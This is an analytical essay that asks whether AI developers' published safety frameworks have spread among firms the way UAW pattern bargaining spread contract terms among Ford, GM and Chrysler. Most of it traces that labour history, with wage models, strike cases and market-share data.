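# Pattern bargaining and the spread of safety commitments among AI developers

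## What pattern bargaining is and what AI developers promise

In pattern bargaining, a union settles with one employer and then seeks the same main terms from that employer's rivals. American unions relied on it for decades in car assembly, steel, trucking and several other industries. The best-known case is the United Auto Workers (UAW), which bargains with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, Chrysler's current owner.

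Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made similar promises about safety. Did these promises spread the way a union contract spreads, with one company committing itself and its rivals then having to match it? The provisional answer is that the practice of publishing a safety policy has spread much further than any particular set of terms. Most of the leading developers now publish one, but the policies differ over what triggers action and what the company must then do. A company that declined to match a stricter rival seems to have faced few consequences, at least until lawmakers took an interest.

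Unlike the carmakers, which all bargained with a single union that could stop production at any of them, AI developers have no common bargaining partner. Governments, employees, customers and researchers each put pressure on some of the companies, with different demands and very different means of backing them up.

### How a contract becomes a pattern

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with an employer on behalf of the employees. The resulting contract sets wages, benefits and many other terms for a fixed number of years. An autoworker who asks alone for a raise has little to bargain with, but a union can threaten a strike that would shut down the plants.

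The UAW prepares that threat publicly. According to the Chicago Fed's *How UAW Negotiations with Ford, GM, and Stellantis Usually Work* (2023), members at each company generally vote in August on whether to authorize a strike, and usually 90% or more vote yes. Authorization lets the union's leaders call a strike if talks fail, but they cannot call a national strike before the current contract expires, so the expiry date works as a deadline for both sides. The union's strike fund held about $825 million in 2023 and paid each striker $500 a week. A strike by all of the roughly 150,000 UAW workers at the three carmakers would have emptied the fund in eleven weeks at most, and sooner once it also paid for medical cover. The fund can support a strike at one company for far longer, and that company loses sales while its rivals keep building cars.

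The target firm is the employer the union chooses to bargain with first, and their contract is the lead settlement. A follower is a firm that adopts terms another firm accepted first. UAW leaders have often picked the company where they expected to make the most progress, though in 2023 they named no single target. *Pattern Bargaining* (Marshall and Merlo, 1999) reduces the practice to three features: the union negotiates with the firms one after another, it chooses the order, and the first agreement sets the pattern for the rest. In the strictest version, the union presents the lead settlement to each later firm as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Real patterns are looser; the carmakers' contracts share wage terms and an expiry date but are not identical, as Marketplace's *After GM, the autoworkers union will turn to Ford and Fiat Chrysler* noted.

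The usual explanation for why a firm agrees to go first is that a pattern "takes labor out of competition". Creane and Davidson's *The Trade-Offs from Pattern Bargaining with Uncertain Production Costs* explains that a carmaker normally resists a raise because a rival that bargains harder will end up with lower costs, but resists less once the rival is sure to pay the same. Marshall and Merlo's model can be used to calculate the effect for two equally productive firms selling interchangeable products. If only one firm raises its wage by a dollar, its output falls by two-thirds of a unit and its rival's rises by a third. If both do, each firm's output falls by only a third of a unit. Profit in the model is the square of output, so a matched raise reduces a firm's profit much less than a lone one. The same reasoning applies to other costs that one firm takes on and its rivals may not, including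 the cost of safety measures.

The follower's consent is harder to explain. Creane and Davidson point out that a follower should treat the take-it-or-leave-it offer as a bluff, since the union would do better to reopen talks if the follower refused. They argue that firms accept a pattern that hurts them today because it will help them when their competitive position changes. Labor Notes' *A Pattern of Retreat* (2010) gives the labour movement's blunter explanation, that unions imposed the pattern on other firms "through strikes if necessary".

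Pattern bargaining can also spread worse terms. In concession bargaining, workers give up terms they had already won, and when one firm gets a cut, the next may demand the same. Some contracts explicitly link firms through a me-too clause, which changes one party's obligations when a rival or another group gets different terms. Similarly, Las Vegas casinos outside the main employers' group often sign agreements that bind them to whatever the group negotiates with the union.

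### What AI developers promise

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable current AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The promises discussed here concern safety policies, disclosure and testing.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will apply. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, the company promises safeguards including filters on dangerous requests, checks on which trusted users may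 bypass them, and security controls.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is the higher of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The version in force in late 2025 required safeguards for such a model even during development, regardless of release plans, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

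A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready. Pausing alone can be expensive, and Anthropic has written some competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises whose force depends on what rival developers do. A related idea is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. By that measure, a release can look acceptable because an equally dangerous model is already on the market.

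Disclosure takes two main forms. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models at a given date and argues how high the overall risk is. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then lists the ways the argument could fail.

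Testing commitments are promises to run particular tests or to let others run them. In 2023 the White House announced that several AI companies would evaluate their systems for self-replication. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes this capacity as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new obstacles. In external testing, an organization other than the developer evaluates the model, so a promise that includes it gives outsiders more information.

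### Five tests for a pattern

Similar documents are weak evidence of a pattern. The labour case suggests five things to look for:

1. An identifiable first mover, corresponding to the target firm.
2. Adoption by rivals within a bounded time.
3. The same terms, and not merely the same subject.
4. A cost for refusing to match.
5. A way to check compliance.

The first mover on safety frameworks is easy to identify. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first one, in September 2023. Timing is harder to judge. In 2019 the UAW finished negotiating and ratifying all three contracts eight weeks after its first tentative agreement, under pressure from contracts that had expired or soon would. AI companies have no common deadline, so anyone applying the test has to choose a time window. A policy adopted years later, after a law required it,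 should count for little.

The main test of whether commitments form a pattern is whether developers adopt the same terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, found that developers' frameworks share many features but differ in their risk tiers and thresholds, in how often developers test, and in how far the promised measures go. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, all include safeguards on deployment, nine include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

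Companies can also define the same threshold differently. OpenAI's biological threshold is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions without either breaking its promise. Carmakers' contracts were not identical either, so it is fair to require safety frameworks to match only on their main terms. These are presumably the threshold, the safeguards attached to it, and what the company does if the safeguards are missing.

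A strike is a severe penalty for refusing to match the pattern. Lost customers, departing staff, a bad rating or a fine could serve the same purpose, but only if the company suffers them because it failed to match. The wage model implies that the disadvantage of going first matters too. In its current policy, Anthropic makes this point about pausing, saying that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

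A carworker can check a wage clause against a pay slip, but outsiders checking an AI company's promise mostly depend on what the company publishes. GovAI notes that even the new risk reports rely largely on self-reporting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks on governance, giving Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%, but warned that a company's internal practice may be better or worse than its framework suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found uneven conduct under earlier voluntary commitments, with companies doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Companies can also change the text of their promises without announcing it, which is the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026).

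### Imitation, common cause and shared source

When one company adopts a practice and others soon do the same, the later companies may be imitating the first, meaning that they acted because it did. But they may all have responded to a common cause, such as a new law or a frightening test result, or copied a shared source, meaning the same third party.

A landmark study in medical sociology treated the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline as social contagion, with one doctor influencing another. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, argued that the study had confounded contagion with the drug companies' marketing, which reached many of the doctors directly. A later reanalysis of the same data disputed their finding and again attributed some of the spread to the doctors' social network. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded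 in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from similarity when people who are alike in unobserved ways also tend to be connected. The same objection applies to claims that AI developers influence one another, because they hire from the same pool and read the same research.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell offered a related classification in 1983. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes it, organizations become similar through rules and dependence, imitation under uncertainty, and professionalization. All three could affect AI developers at once.

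Anthropic favours imitation as an explanation for its own case. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But Anthropic moved first and is describing its own influence, and the timing is also consistent with other explanations. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already consulting several parties on such policies in September 2023. It published a list of key components with sample language for each, and hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Two companies that drew on that list would have similar policies even if neither had read the other's. Law is a common cause of later documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices align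 with Californian and European rules.

These explanations do leave different traces, though none is conclusive.

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The follower acts after the first mover, borrows its peculiar terms, and cites it or revises when it revises |
| Common cause | Companies act around the date of the same event, including companies that do not compete closely |
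| Shared source | Texts resemble the third party's template more than they resemble one another |

If safety commitments spread because developers imitate one another, other developers may follow the leader as readily when it weakens its commitments as when it strengthens them. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If developers make similar commitments because of a law, they are less likely to follow the leader's retreat, but repealing the law becomes a greater risk.

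In pattern bargaining, the union took the terms it had won from one employer to the next and backed them with the threat of a strike. General Motors matched Ford's contract under that pressure. METR has carried language between AI developers but cannot compel them to adopt it, while governments can compel only the companies within their jurisdiction. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to fill this gap by organizing workers across the AI labs, who could then demand slower development from several employers at once. Anthropic says it would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and judge whether each one's argument for safety is adequate.

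## How one carmaker's contract spread to the others

The UAW has always bargained with General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler separately, even in the decades when their contracts were nearly the same. Ford's first contract with the union, in June 1941, already required the company to pay at least as much in each job classification as its major competitor, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Ford Motor Company June 1941-September 1973* (1973). Walter Reuther, who became the union's president in 1946, told its executive board that year that no economic objective was more important than equal pay for equal work across the industry, according to the Chicago Fed. Labor Notes explains that some unions pursued the same aim through a master agreement, a single contract covering several employers.

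### A bargaining round, step by step

Preparation for a round of bargaining takes most of a year. Members submit demands through their local unions, and delegates at a special convention, usually in March, agree on priorities. Talks open at all three companies in mid-July. The union asks each company for financial data and presents its wage demands a few weeks later. If it chooses a target, it generally announces it after Labor Day, shortly before the contracts expire in mid-September. If the target has not settled by then, the union's leaders can extend the contracts and keep talking, switch to another company, or call a strike.

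About 3,000 United Auto Workers delegates met in April 1967, and talks with Ford, GM and Chrysler opened on successive days in July. On August 29 all three companies made similar offers, including a first-year raise of 13 cents an hour. The union rejected them and on September 1 named Ford as its target. At midnight on September 6 about 160,000 workers walked out, closing about 100 Ford plants and other facilities in 25 states, while GM and Chrysler kept building cars.

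Union members at GM and Chrysler were still earning wages, so they could help pay for the strike at Ford. A month into the strike, a special convention raised dues by $20 a month to support the strikers. The union and Ford reached an agreement on October 22, and members ratified it within three days. Ford's workers got raises of 20 cents an hour in the first year and 3% in each of the next two. Ford got a limit on cost-of-living adjustments, which all three companies had asked for in August. The contract then set the pattern for GM and Chrysler, and for makers of car parts, farm and construction equipment, and aircraft, so those companies could expect the limit as well as the raises.

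A company that accepted the whole pattern could still face strikes, because the national contract left work rules and similar matters to each plant. In 1964, seven weeks after a national agreement, 25,500 workers struck nine Ford plants over overtime, production quotas and other work rules. When the 1967 strike officially ended, 33 of Ford's 101 bargaining units still had local disputes, and fewer than half of the strikers went straight back to work.

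Once members at the target have ratified their contract, the union turns to the next firm. In 1970 it struck GM from mid-September, while Ford's employees kept working without a contract. After GM settled on November 11, the union set Ford a deadline of December 7. Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, said Ford would probably follow GM's terms "almost 100 percent". The last issue was when the first raise would start. The union wanted September 15 and Ford wanted a date after ratification; they agreed on November 2.

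Sometimes the union wanted more from the next carmaker than it had won from the first. In September 1961 it turned down a Ford offer similar to the contract GM had signed five days earlier, hoping for better terms. Ford and the union later agreed on wages, but not on outside contracting, production standards or the number of union representatives on the company payroll. These disagreements led to the first authorized company-wide strike at Ford since 1941.

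Chrysler could not quite meet the lead settlement, which was a minimum for Ford, so it got easier terms that year. Heavy layoffs had drained its fund for laid-off workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Chrysler Corporation, 1939-66* (1967). The union let the company put part of the workers' annual raises, eventually 5 cents an hour, into a reserve for the fund. Workers got that money back in their pay in June 1964.

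### Three terms and their followers

Between 1948 and 1955 the union won three new kinds of benefit and spread them through the three companies at very different speeds.

| Term | First carmaker | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-living and annual raises | GM, 1948 | Ford, September 1950; Chrysler, December 1950 |
| Employer-paid pensions | Ford, 1949 | Chrysler, May 1950; GM, 1950 |
| Supplementary unemployment benefits | Ford, June 1955 | GM, June 1955; Chrysler, September 1955 |

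The union won two pay provisions at GM without a strike, according to a union history published by MotorCities. A cost-of-living allowance moved wages with consumer prices, and an "annual improvement factor" gave workers a yearly raise for rising productivity. Ford and Chrysler adopted neither at first, and both gave a flat raise of 13 cents an hour in 1948.

Ford adopted the formula on September 4, 1950, replacing a contract that had a year and a half left to run. The new contract began with an allowance of 8 cents an hour, which could rise or fall every three months, and provided a further 4 cents each June from 1951 to 1954. Chrysler followed on December 11, replacing a contract only seven months old. It counted a 10-cent raise from August as part of its allowance and added a cent. Ford's allowance had risen by 3 cents, so by Christmas both allowances were 11 cents. By the spring of 1953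 both were 24 cents.

Neither follower's contract was about to expire. Inflation may also explain their timing, since the allowance rose by 5 cents in March 1951 alone and workers would have wanted protection from rising prices whatever GM had done. But inflation can hardly explain why two companies adopted the same 4-cent raise on the same dates. Both dealt with the same union, which knew exactly what each had signed. Later changes spread much faster. When GM and the union revised their contract in May 1953, Ford amended its own three days later and Chrysler two days after that. Both added a cent to the annual raise and moved 19 cents of the allowance into basic wages.

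Pensions spread less smoothly. In 1947 Ford offered its workers a choice between a pension and a raise, and they took the raise. The offer still helped convince Reuther that Ford was the company to press, according to *1947 Ford offers workers a pension plan for the first time*, a short web history. By 1949 the union was campaigning against what Masino, in *History of UAW Pensions*, calls a double standard, since Ford's executives already had secure retirements. Under threat of a strike, Ford agreed to pay $20 million a year into a fund. A worker with 30 years' service would retire on $100 a month, with Ford making up whatever Social Security, the federal pension, didn't cover.

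Talks at Chrysler began in June 1949 with wages and grew to include pensions and insurance. The company refused to guarantee funding for its pensions, according to a timeline from Catholic Online, and the union struck. The strike lasted 100 days by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count and 104 by the union's, ending in May 1950. GM agreed to a pension the same year. The Chrysler strike is the clearest case in these rounds of a follower being struck for refusing to match the pattern. If the timeline is right, the dispute was over funding, which determines whether a promised pension can be paid.

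Supplementary unemployment benefits began as a more ambitious demand for a guaranteed annual wage or guaranteed employment, which UAW conventions in 1951 and 1953 had made the union's main goal. With its contract about to expire on June 1, 1955, Ford offered a stock-purchase plan and an income stabilization plan, which the union declined. On May 31 Ford proposed a trust fund that would top up the state benefits of laid-off workers. The union accepted the principle and postponed its strike deadline to June 6. TIME's *Autos* (1955), dated June 6, predicted a strike unless one side backed down. The two sides settled by noon that day, a few hours after the deadline.

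GM settled the same month, and Chrysler signed on September 1 after a strike of a single shift. Ford and Chrysler also agreed to the same annual raise, the greater of 6 cents an hour or 2.5%. Chrysler went further than the shared terms by ending almost all its regional pay differences.

The other carmakers thus took from a few days to more than two years to follow, so a year's delay by a rival AI developer does not rule out a similar pattern. However, the carmakers' terms were specific enough to compare to the cent.

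### Taking wages out of competition

Suppose that Ford and GM each need 30 hours of labour to build a car, and Ford agrees to a raise of $1 an hour. Each Ford now costs $30 more to build. If GM's wages stay the same, Ford can raise its price and lose buyers to GM, or keep its price and earn $30 less on every car. If GM pays the same raise, its cars also cost $30 more, and neither company gains an advantage over the other. Both may still lose sales, because some people will put off buying a car if prices go up. Ford also remains at a disadvantage against any carmaker that doesn't adopt the pattern.

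Once Ford has signed, it has a reason to hope that the union succeeds at GM, and it may even profit from the pattern. If GM needs 40 hours to build a similar car, the same raise costs GM $40 per car, $10 more than it costs Ford. Ford seems to have seen such an opportunity in the 1990s. In 1999, after Ford had been the target for two contracts in a row, Just Auto reported that the company saw advantages in shaping a pattern that would suit it and hurt GM. The union wanted to make layoffs expensive, which would presumably have cost GM more than Ford because GM was thought to need 50,000 fewer workers.

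The follower, by contrast, could keep a $30 advantage by refusing the raise, since its rival is already paying it, but the threat of a strike can outweigh that advantage. For a follower that sells a million cars a year at a profit of $500 each, the raise would cost $90 million over a three-year contract. A strike would cost about $9.6 million in lost profit each week, if the lost buyers never came back. Holding out would save money only if the union gave in within about nine weeks, and a strike as long as Chrysler's in 1950 would cost $137 million. Passing some of the raise on to customers, as its rival is also likely to do, makes holding out even less attractive.

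The size of the handicap depends on how much labour goes into the product. For the Detroit carmakers, labour's share of a vehicle's price fell from 15% in 2008 to 6.7% in 2014, according to a Just Auto report.

### Why a union prefers a pattern, and why firms might accept one

Marshall and Merlo asked which way of bargaining earns a union the most. In their model, one union faces two firms, which compete by choosing how much to produce. The union tries to maximize the total wage bill. If talks with one firm break down, that firm earns nothing and its rival has the market to itself, so the union still collects wages from the rival. The UAW had this advantage in 1967. Nobody strikes in the model, though, because both sides know everything relevant and settle at once.

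The formulas give the results below for two equally efficient firms selling interchangeable products. Wages are shown as fractions of the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product, and the other figures are scaled to match.

| How the union bargains | Wage, first firm | Wage, second firm | Total wage bill | Profit, first firm | Profit, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both firms at once | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
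| One after the other, no pattern | 0.305 | 0.277 | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| One after the other, with a pattern | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.154 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Pattern bargaining raises wages by 44% and cuts each firm's profit by 27% compared with bargaining at both firms at once. The union gets more because the first firm resists less when its rival must pay the same wage. When the union bargains with one firm after the other without a pattern, an extra dollar in the first firm's wage raises the second firm's wage by only 50 cents.

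The advantage weakens if one firm is much less efficient. If it needs a quarter more labour for each car, a raise adds $1.25 to its costs per car for every dollar it adds to its rival's, and the efficient firm may concede the raise partly to hurt the other. This is a problem for the union, which earns less as the market moves towards monopoly. When the gap in efficiency is large enough, the union does better to equalize labour costs per car, which means accepting lower wages at the weaker firm. In the extreme case of interchangeable products, a common wage drives out a firm that needs at least twice as much labour as its rival.

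The model implies that a union seeking equal wages will choose the more efficient firm as its target. Marshall and Merlo point out that the UAW never picked American Motors, a distant fourth among the carmakers. But in 2015 it picked Fiat Chrysler, which was smaller than Ford or GM. About 45% of Fiat Chrysler's hourly workers were on a lower pay tier for recent hires, compared with 28% at Ford and 20% at GM, and the union wanted to narrow the gap between the tiers. Kristin Dziczek, a labour analyst, told Reuters that the two larger companies were "not going to choke on a Fiat Chrysler pattern". Starting with the company for which a term is most expensive can make it harder for the others to say they cannot afford it.

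Marshall and Merlo suggest that firms may accept a pattern that lowers their profits because it can keep out new competitors. If the union bargains with three firms in turn without a pattern, a newcomer that goes last pays the lowest wage and earns 0.035 before setup costs. With a pattern, it earns 0.022. A newcomer whose setup costs lie between those figures will stay out if it expects a pattern. The two existing firms then earn 0.036 each, more than any of the three would have earned without a pattern, and the union is also better off. The argument depends on the newcomer having to hire union members, so it gives carmakers no reason to accept a pattern that a non-union factory can undercut.

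In Creane and Davidson's model, where firms are unsure of their future competitive position, the union and the firms can all prefer a pattern if the firms' other costs differ enough. Consumers lose in that case, and Creane and Davidson suggest this is one reason pattern bargaining often meets political opposition. Both models show that firms could have sensible reasons to accept a pattern, but the carmakers' executives may not have reasoned this way. The strike at Chrysler suggests that they accepted it largely because they feared a shutdown.

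### How closely the contracts matched

Contracts outside the largest firms matched the pattern much less closely. Alexander (1959), in *Variations from Pattern Bargaining*, studied 140 UAW bargaining units in Detroit whose employers were not car companies. He interviewed union officials in 1953 and 1955 and checked whether each unit had three terms by then standard in the car contracts: cost-of-living adjustments, annual improvement raises and pensions.

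| Employees in the unit | Units studied | Lacking at least one term | Lacking all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 500–1,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 200–500 | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| 100–200 | 29 | 21 | 10 |
| Under 100 | 62 | 55 | 40 |

The workers were in the same city and the same union, and they could read about the car settlements in the newspapers. Yet 99 of the 140 units lacked at least one of the terms, and 90 of those 99 had no pension. The union's head office knew this and often formally accepted it. One official told Alexander, "You can't go in with a 'policy' in these cases."

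The officials had many reasons for settling for less. Some employers were close to failing, or competed with cheaper Southern suppliers. Others laid people off so often that a strike would hardly have hurt them. In one small plant with nine workers ready to retire, a pension would have cost around 25 cents an hour, nearly twice the flat raise that Ford and Chrysler gave in 1948. Where the workforce was young, or few people expected to stay, the members themselves often preferred cash to a pension. Alexander had expected members to demand whatever the carworkers had won, but he found only a few cases where they did.

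A workplace's terms also depended on who owned it. GM's garages often had the same benefits as its factories, even when the national contract did not cover them. A UAW plant owned by a steel company tended to get the terms that the steelworkers' union had negotiated with the parent company. Each company wanted consistency among its own plants and feared that if it made a concession at one, workers at the others would demand the same.

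Alexander's table somewhat overstates the gap. The union regarded cost-of-living and annual raises as essential only in long contracts, and small employers usually signed for a year or two, after which the union could bargain over wages again. Counting firms rather than workers can also mislead. In 1953 only about a fifth of the companies with at least 100 employees that bargained with the UAW had pension plans, but those plans covered about three-quarters of the union's members. Counting the AI developers that have adopted a safety measure can mislead in the same way, since a few developers train most of the strongest models.

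Alexander reports that George Seltzer's 1951 study of the steelworkers' union also found significant departures from the pattern. Besides competition between employers, Seltzer listed other reasons for a union to want uniform terms. Such terms prevent employers from playing one group of workers off against another, and they spare the union's leaders complaints from members who got less. Levinson's 1960 case study of the UAW likewise treated the union's policy towards firms in crisis and companies outside the car industry separately from its ordinary wage policy.

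Budd (1992), in *The Determinants and Extent of UAW Pattern Bargaining*, measured the effect over a longer period. He used data on UAW contracts in many industries to estimate how closely their wage levels and percentage raises followed the target's settlement in the same round. The target's settlement had a large and statistically significant effect in both 1955–79 and 1987–90, though the effect was considerably smaller in the later years. The size of the bargaining unit and its industry mattered in both periods. A firm's financial health had little influence on whether it followed the pattern in the earlier period, but an important influence in the later one. This does not entirely fit with Alexander's interviews, in which officials mentioned a firm's or industry's economic position more often than any other factor. The officials may have been describing the hard cases, or size and industry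 in Budd's data may already have captured much of the financial weakness they had in mind.

Contracts can also resemble one another because each repeats the one before it. Erickson (2001), in *Longitudinal stability in union wage determination*, examined the carmakers' UAW contracts from 1970 to 1999 and found evidence of stable rules for setting wages. After the concessions of the early 1980s, the union and the companies apparently returned to a variant of their earlier rules. To the extent that the carmakers all reused the same formula, their raises would have been similar in each round even if none had looked at the latest lead settlement.

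## Why the carmakers' pattern weakened

The run of nearly identical contracts ended at Chrysler in 1979. The company's share of the American market fell from 16% in 1967 to 8.6% in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*. In the fall of 1979, the UAW accepted a three-year contract worth $203 million less than the ones it had signed with GM and Ford, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union, in rare move, proposes to grant Chrysler new concessions*.

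Much of the saving came from delay. Ford and GM workers would get eight paid personal holidays in 1980, while Chrysler workers would get none until 1981, which saved the company $73 million, according to Labor Notes' *Labor History*. Increases for Chrysler's retirees started late and at 70% of the GM and Ford level, which saved another $49 million. Active workers were due to return to the pattern by November 1981. The union had made a similar allowance for Chrysler in 1961, and workers recovered that money within three years.

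This time Chrysler kept needing more concessions. Congress demanded further cuts before it would guarantee the company's loans, and by January 1980 the total had reached $446 million. *Organized labor in 1981* (Ruben, 1982) reports that the unions gave up another $622 million a year later, when Chrysler's chairman was predicting bankruptcy within weeks. By 1982 Chrysler workers earned about $2.60 an hour less than workers at GM and Ford, a difference of about $78 on a car that takes 30 hours to build.

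### How the cuts spread

In 1981 GM and Ford also asked the union to reopen their contracts, arguing that they could not compete with Chrysler or foreign carmakers while paying more for labour. The union replied that the two companies were in better financial shape than Chrysler and could wait until their contracts expired in September 1982. According to Labor Notes' *Concessions Didn't Work Then and They Won't Now*, GM's chief, Roger Smith, answered, "You cannot have a two-tier wage industry." Smith was using Walter Reuther's principle of equal pay across the industry to argue for lower labour costs.

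The union made concessions as sales collapsed. Talks at GM failed in January 1982, but Ford and the union reached a deal in mid-February. Ford's workers got no fixed raises, lost their paid personal holidays and had to wait 18 months for three of their cost-of-living increases (Ruben, 1983, *Collective bargaining in 1982*). In return, Ford promised that for two years it would not close plants because of work it had moved to outside suppliers, and guaranteed an income to long-serving workers it later laid off. The deal led GM and the union to resume talks, and they settled in March on comparable terms.

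GM's contract saved the company about $2 an hour, or 10% of its labour cost, according to *Voting for Wage Concessions* (Kaufman and Martinez-Vazquez, 1988). That is about $60 on a car that took 30 hours of labour to build. Only 52% of the union members who voted approved the contract.

The recession, which affected all the carmakers, explains part of this. American car production fell from 9.2 million in 1978 to 5.1 million in 1982, and GM had 140,000 workers on indefinite layoff, so GM would probably have sought savings even if Chrysler had never received any. But the recession does not explain why GM's contract resembled Ford's so closely, or why talks that had failed in January succeeded once Ford had signed. The union had carried the terms of a lead settlement to the next company, as it usually did, but now the terms were worse for workers.

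Some employers wanted an automatic link between their wages and their competitors'. In 1982 Iowa Beef Processors, a meatpacker, demanded a pay cut of $2 an hour and a me-too clause that could only lower wages, by letting the company cut pay again if its competitors did. Its workers in Nebraska struck, and eventually went back to work under the terms of their expired contracts.

Chrysler's exemption ended, though not on schedule. According to Ruben (1986), in *Labor and management continue to combat mutual problems in 1985*, the company earned a record $2.4 billion in 1984, and its workers regained parity with GM and Ford in 1985 after a two-week strike.

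### Had pattern bargaining died?

Audrey Freedman and William Fulmer argued in 1982 that pattern bargaining was finished. Ready (1990), in *Is Pattern Bargaining Dead?*, disagreed. Freedman's claim rested on what managers believed about their own bargaining, so Ready used wage data from the same source to measure the percentage differences between wages. These differences were smaller in 1983 than in 1977, which Ready took to mean that pattern bargaining had increased.

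The wage evidence and the managers' accounts could both have been partly right. Wages also converge when higher-paying companies cut theirs to match a lower-paying rival, and a measure of wage spread cannot distinguish that from a union imposing a common raise. Managers who said that bargaining had changed may have noticed that the companies, rather than the union, were now making the demands.

Erickson (1996) compared contract clauses in the car, aerospace and farm equipment industries from 1970 to 1995. In the 1970s, wages followed a strong pattern both within and between the industries. The pattern weakened in the 1980s, then returned among the big carmakers late in the decade. Budd found that the carmakers' settlements had less influence on other employers by then. Together, these findings suggest that the pattern narrowed to the three companies where it had started.

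### A rival outside the contract

One company's weakness can explain the union's concessions in 1979, but not those it was still making thirty years later. By then the carmakers were also competing with foreign companies that built cars in the United States. Honda began doing so in 1982, Nissan in 1983 and Toyota in 1984, according to Klier (2010), and most of the foreign-owned plants that opened over the following decades had no union.

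Suppose Ford, GM and a carmaker with no union each need 30 hours of labour to build a car. If Ford and GM both agree to a raise of $1 an hour, their cars will cost $30 more to build, while the third company's will cost the same. Ford and GM will lose buyers to it.

Extending Marshall and Merlo's model to three equally efficient firms shows how much protection remains.

| Who pays the extra dollar | Change in output, first firm | Change in output, third firm |
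|---|---|---|
| The first firm only | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| The first and second firms | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| All three | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first firm to give a raise loses less if one rival matches it, but it gets only half the protection it would have if all its rivals did. The firm outside the pattern gains twice as much when two rivals give raises as when one does. So when a union extends its pattern to every company but one, it increases that company's advantage from being outside it.

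The real gap was far wider than $30. In 2005 an hour of labour cost Ford $64.88 and the foreign-owned plants $44.33, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The Decline and Resurgence of the U.S. Auto Industry*. At 30 hours a car, the difference comes to $617. Wages made up only $3.62 of the hourly gap, and the rest was benefits and other costs, including pensions and health care for retired workers. The pensions the union had won in 1949 and 1950 were expensive for companies with generations of retirees, while a factory opened in the 1980s had few retirees to support.

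The union sometimes accepted lower pay and benefits from newcomers, as it did at Mazda's plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to persuade the company to build cars in the United States instead of importing them. Ruben reported that the plant expected an advantage of about $6 an hour, or $180 on a car that took 30 hours to build, when it opened in 1987. Most other foreign-owned plants stayed non-union, and the reasons are disputed. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, says their workers showed little enthusiasm for joining. The labour journalist David Moberg blames managers who used fear and threats to defeat organizing drives.

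Trucking shows the effect of new entrants more clearly, because the date the industry opened to them is known. Before 1980, federal rules largely protected established trucking companies from competition. Congress removed much of that protection in July 1980, and by the end of 1982 about 8,000 non-union companies had entered the business and 234 unionized ones had closed. Labor Notes reported that the Teamsters' national freight contract, which once covered more than 400,000 workers, covered about 50,000 by 2010. The industry had employed 870,000 in 2008.

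### Falling market share and unequal costs

Klier's *From tail fins to hybrids* traces the decline in the Detroit carmakers' share of American car sales from its peak of 94.5% in 1955. The table adds later figures from ITIF's *Assessing the Evolving Global Competitiveness of the US Auto Industry* (2026), the Chicago Fed's *Recent UAW Contracts with Ford, GM, and Stellantis* (2023) and *One of Five*, a newsletter by the industry analyst Mercer. The figures from 1980 onwards include light trucks.

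| Year | Detroit carmakers' share of US sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 94.5% | Klier |
| 1965 | 92% | ITIF |
| 1980 | 73% | Klier |
| 1996 | 72.5% | Chicago Fed |
| 1999 | 67% | Chicago Fed |
| 2005 | 56% | Chicago Fed |
| 2009 | 44% | Chicago Fed |
| 2015 | 45% | ITIF |
| 2024 | 38% | ITIF |
| 2025 | 37% | Mercer |

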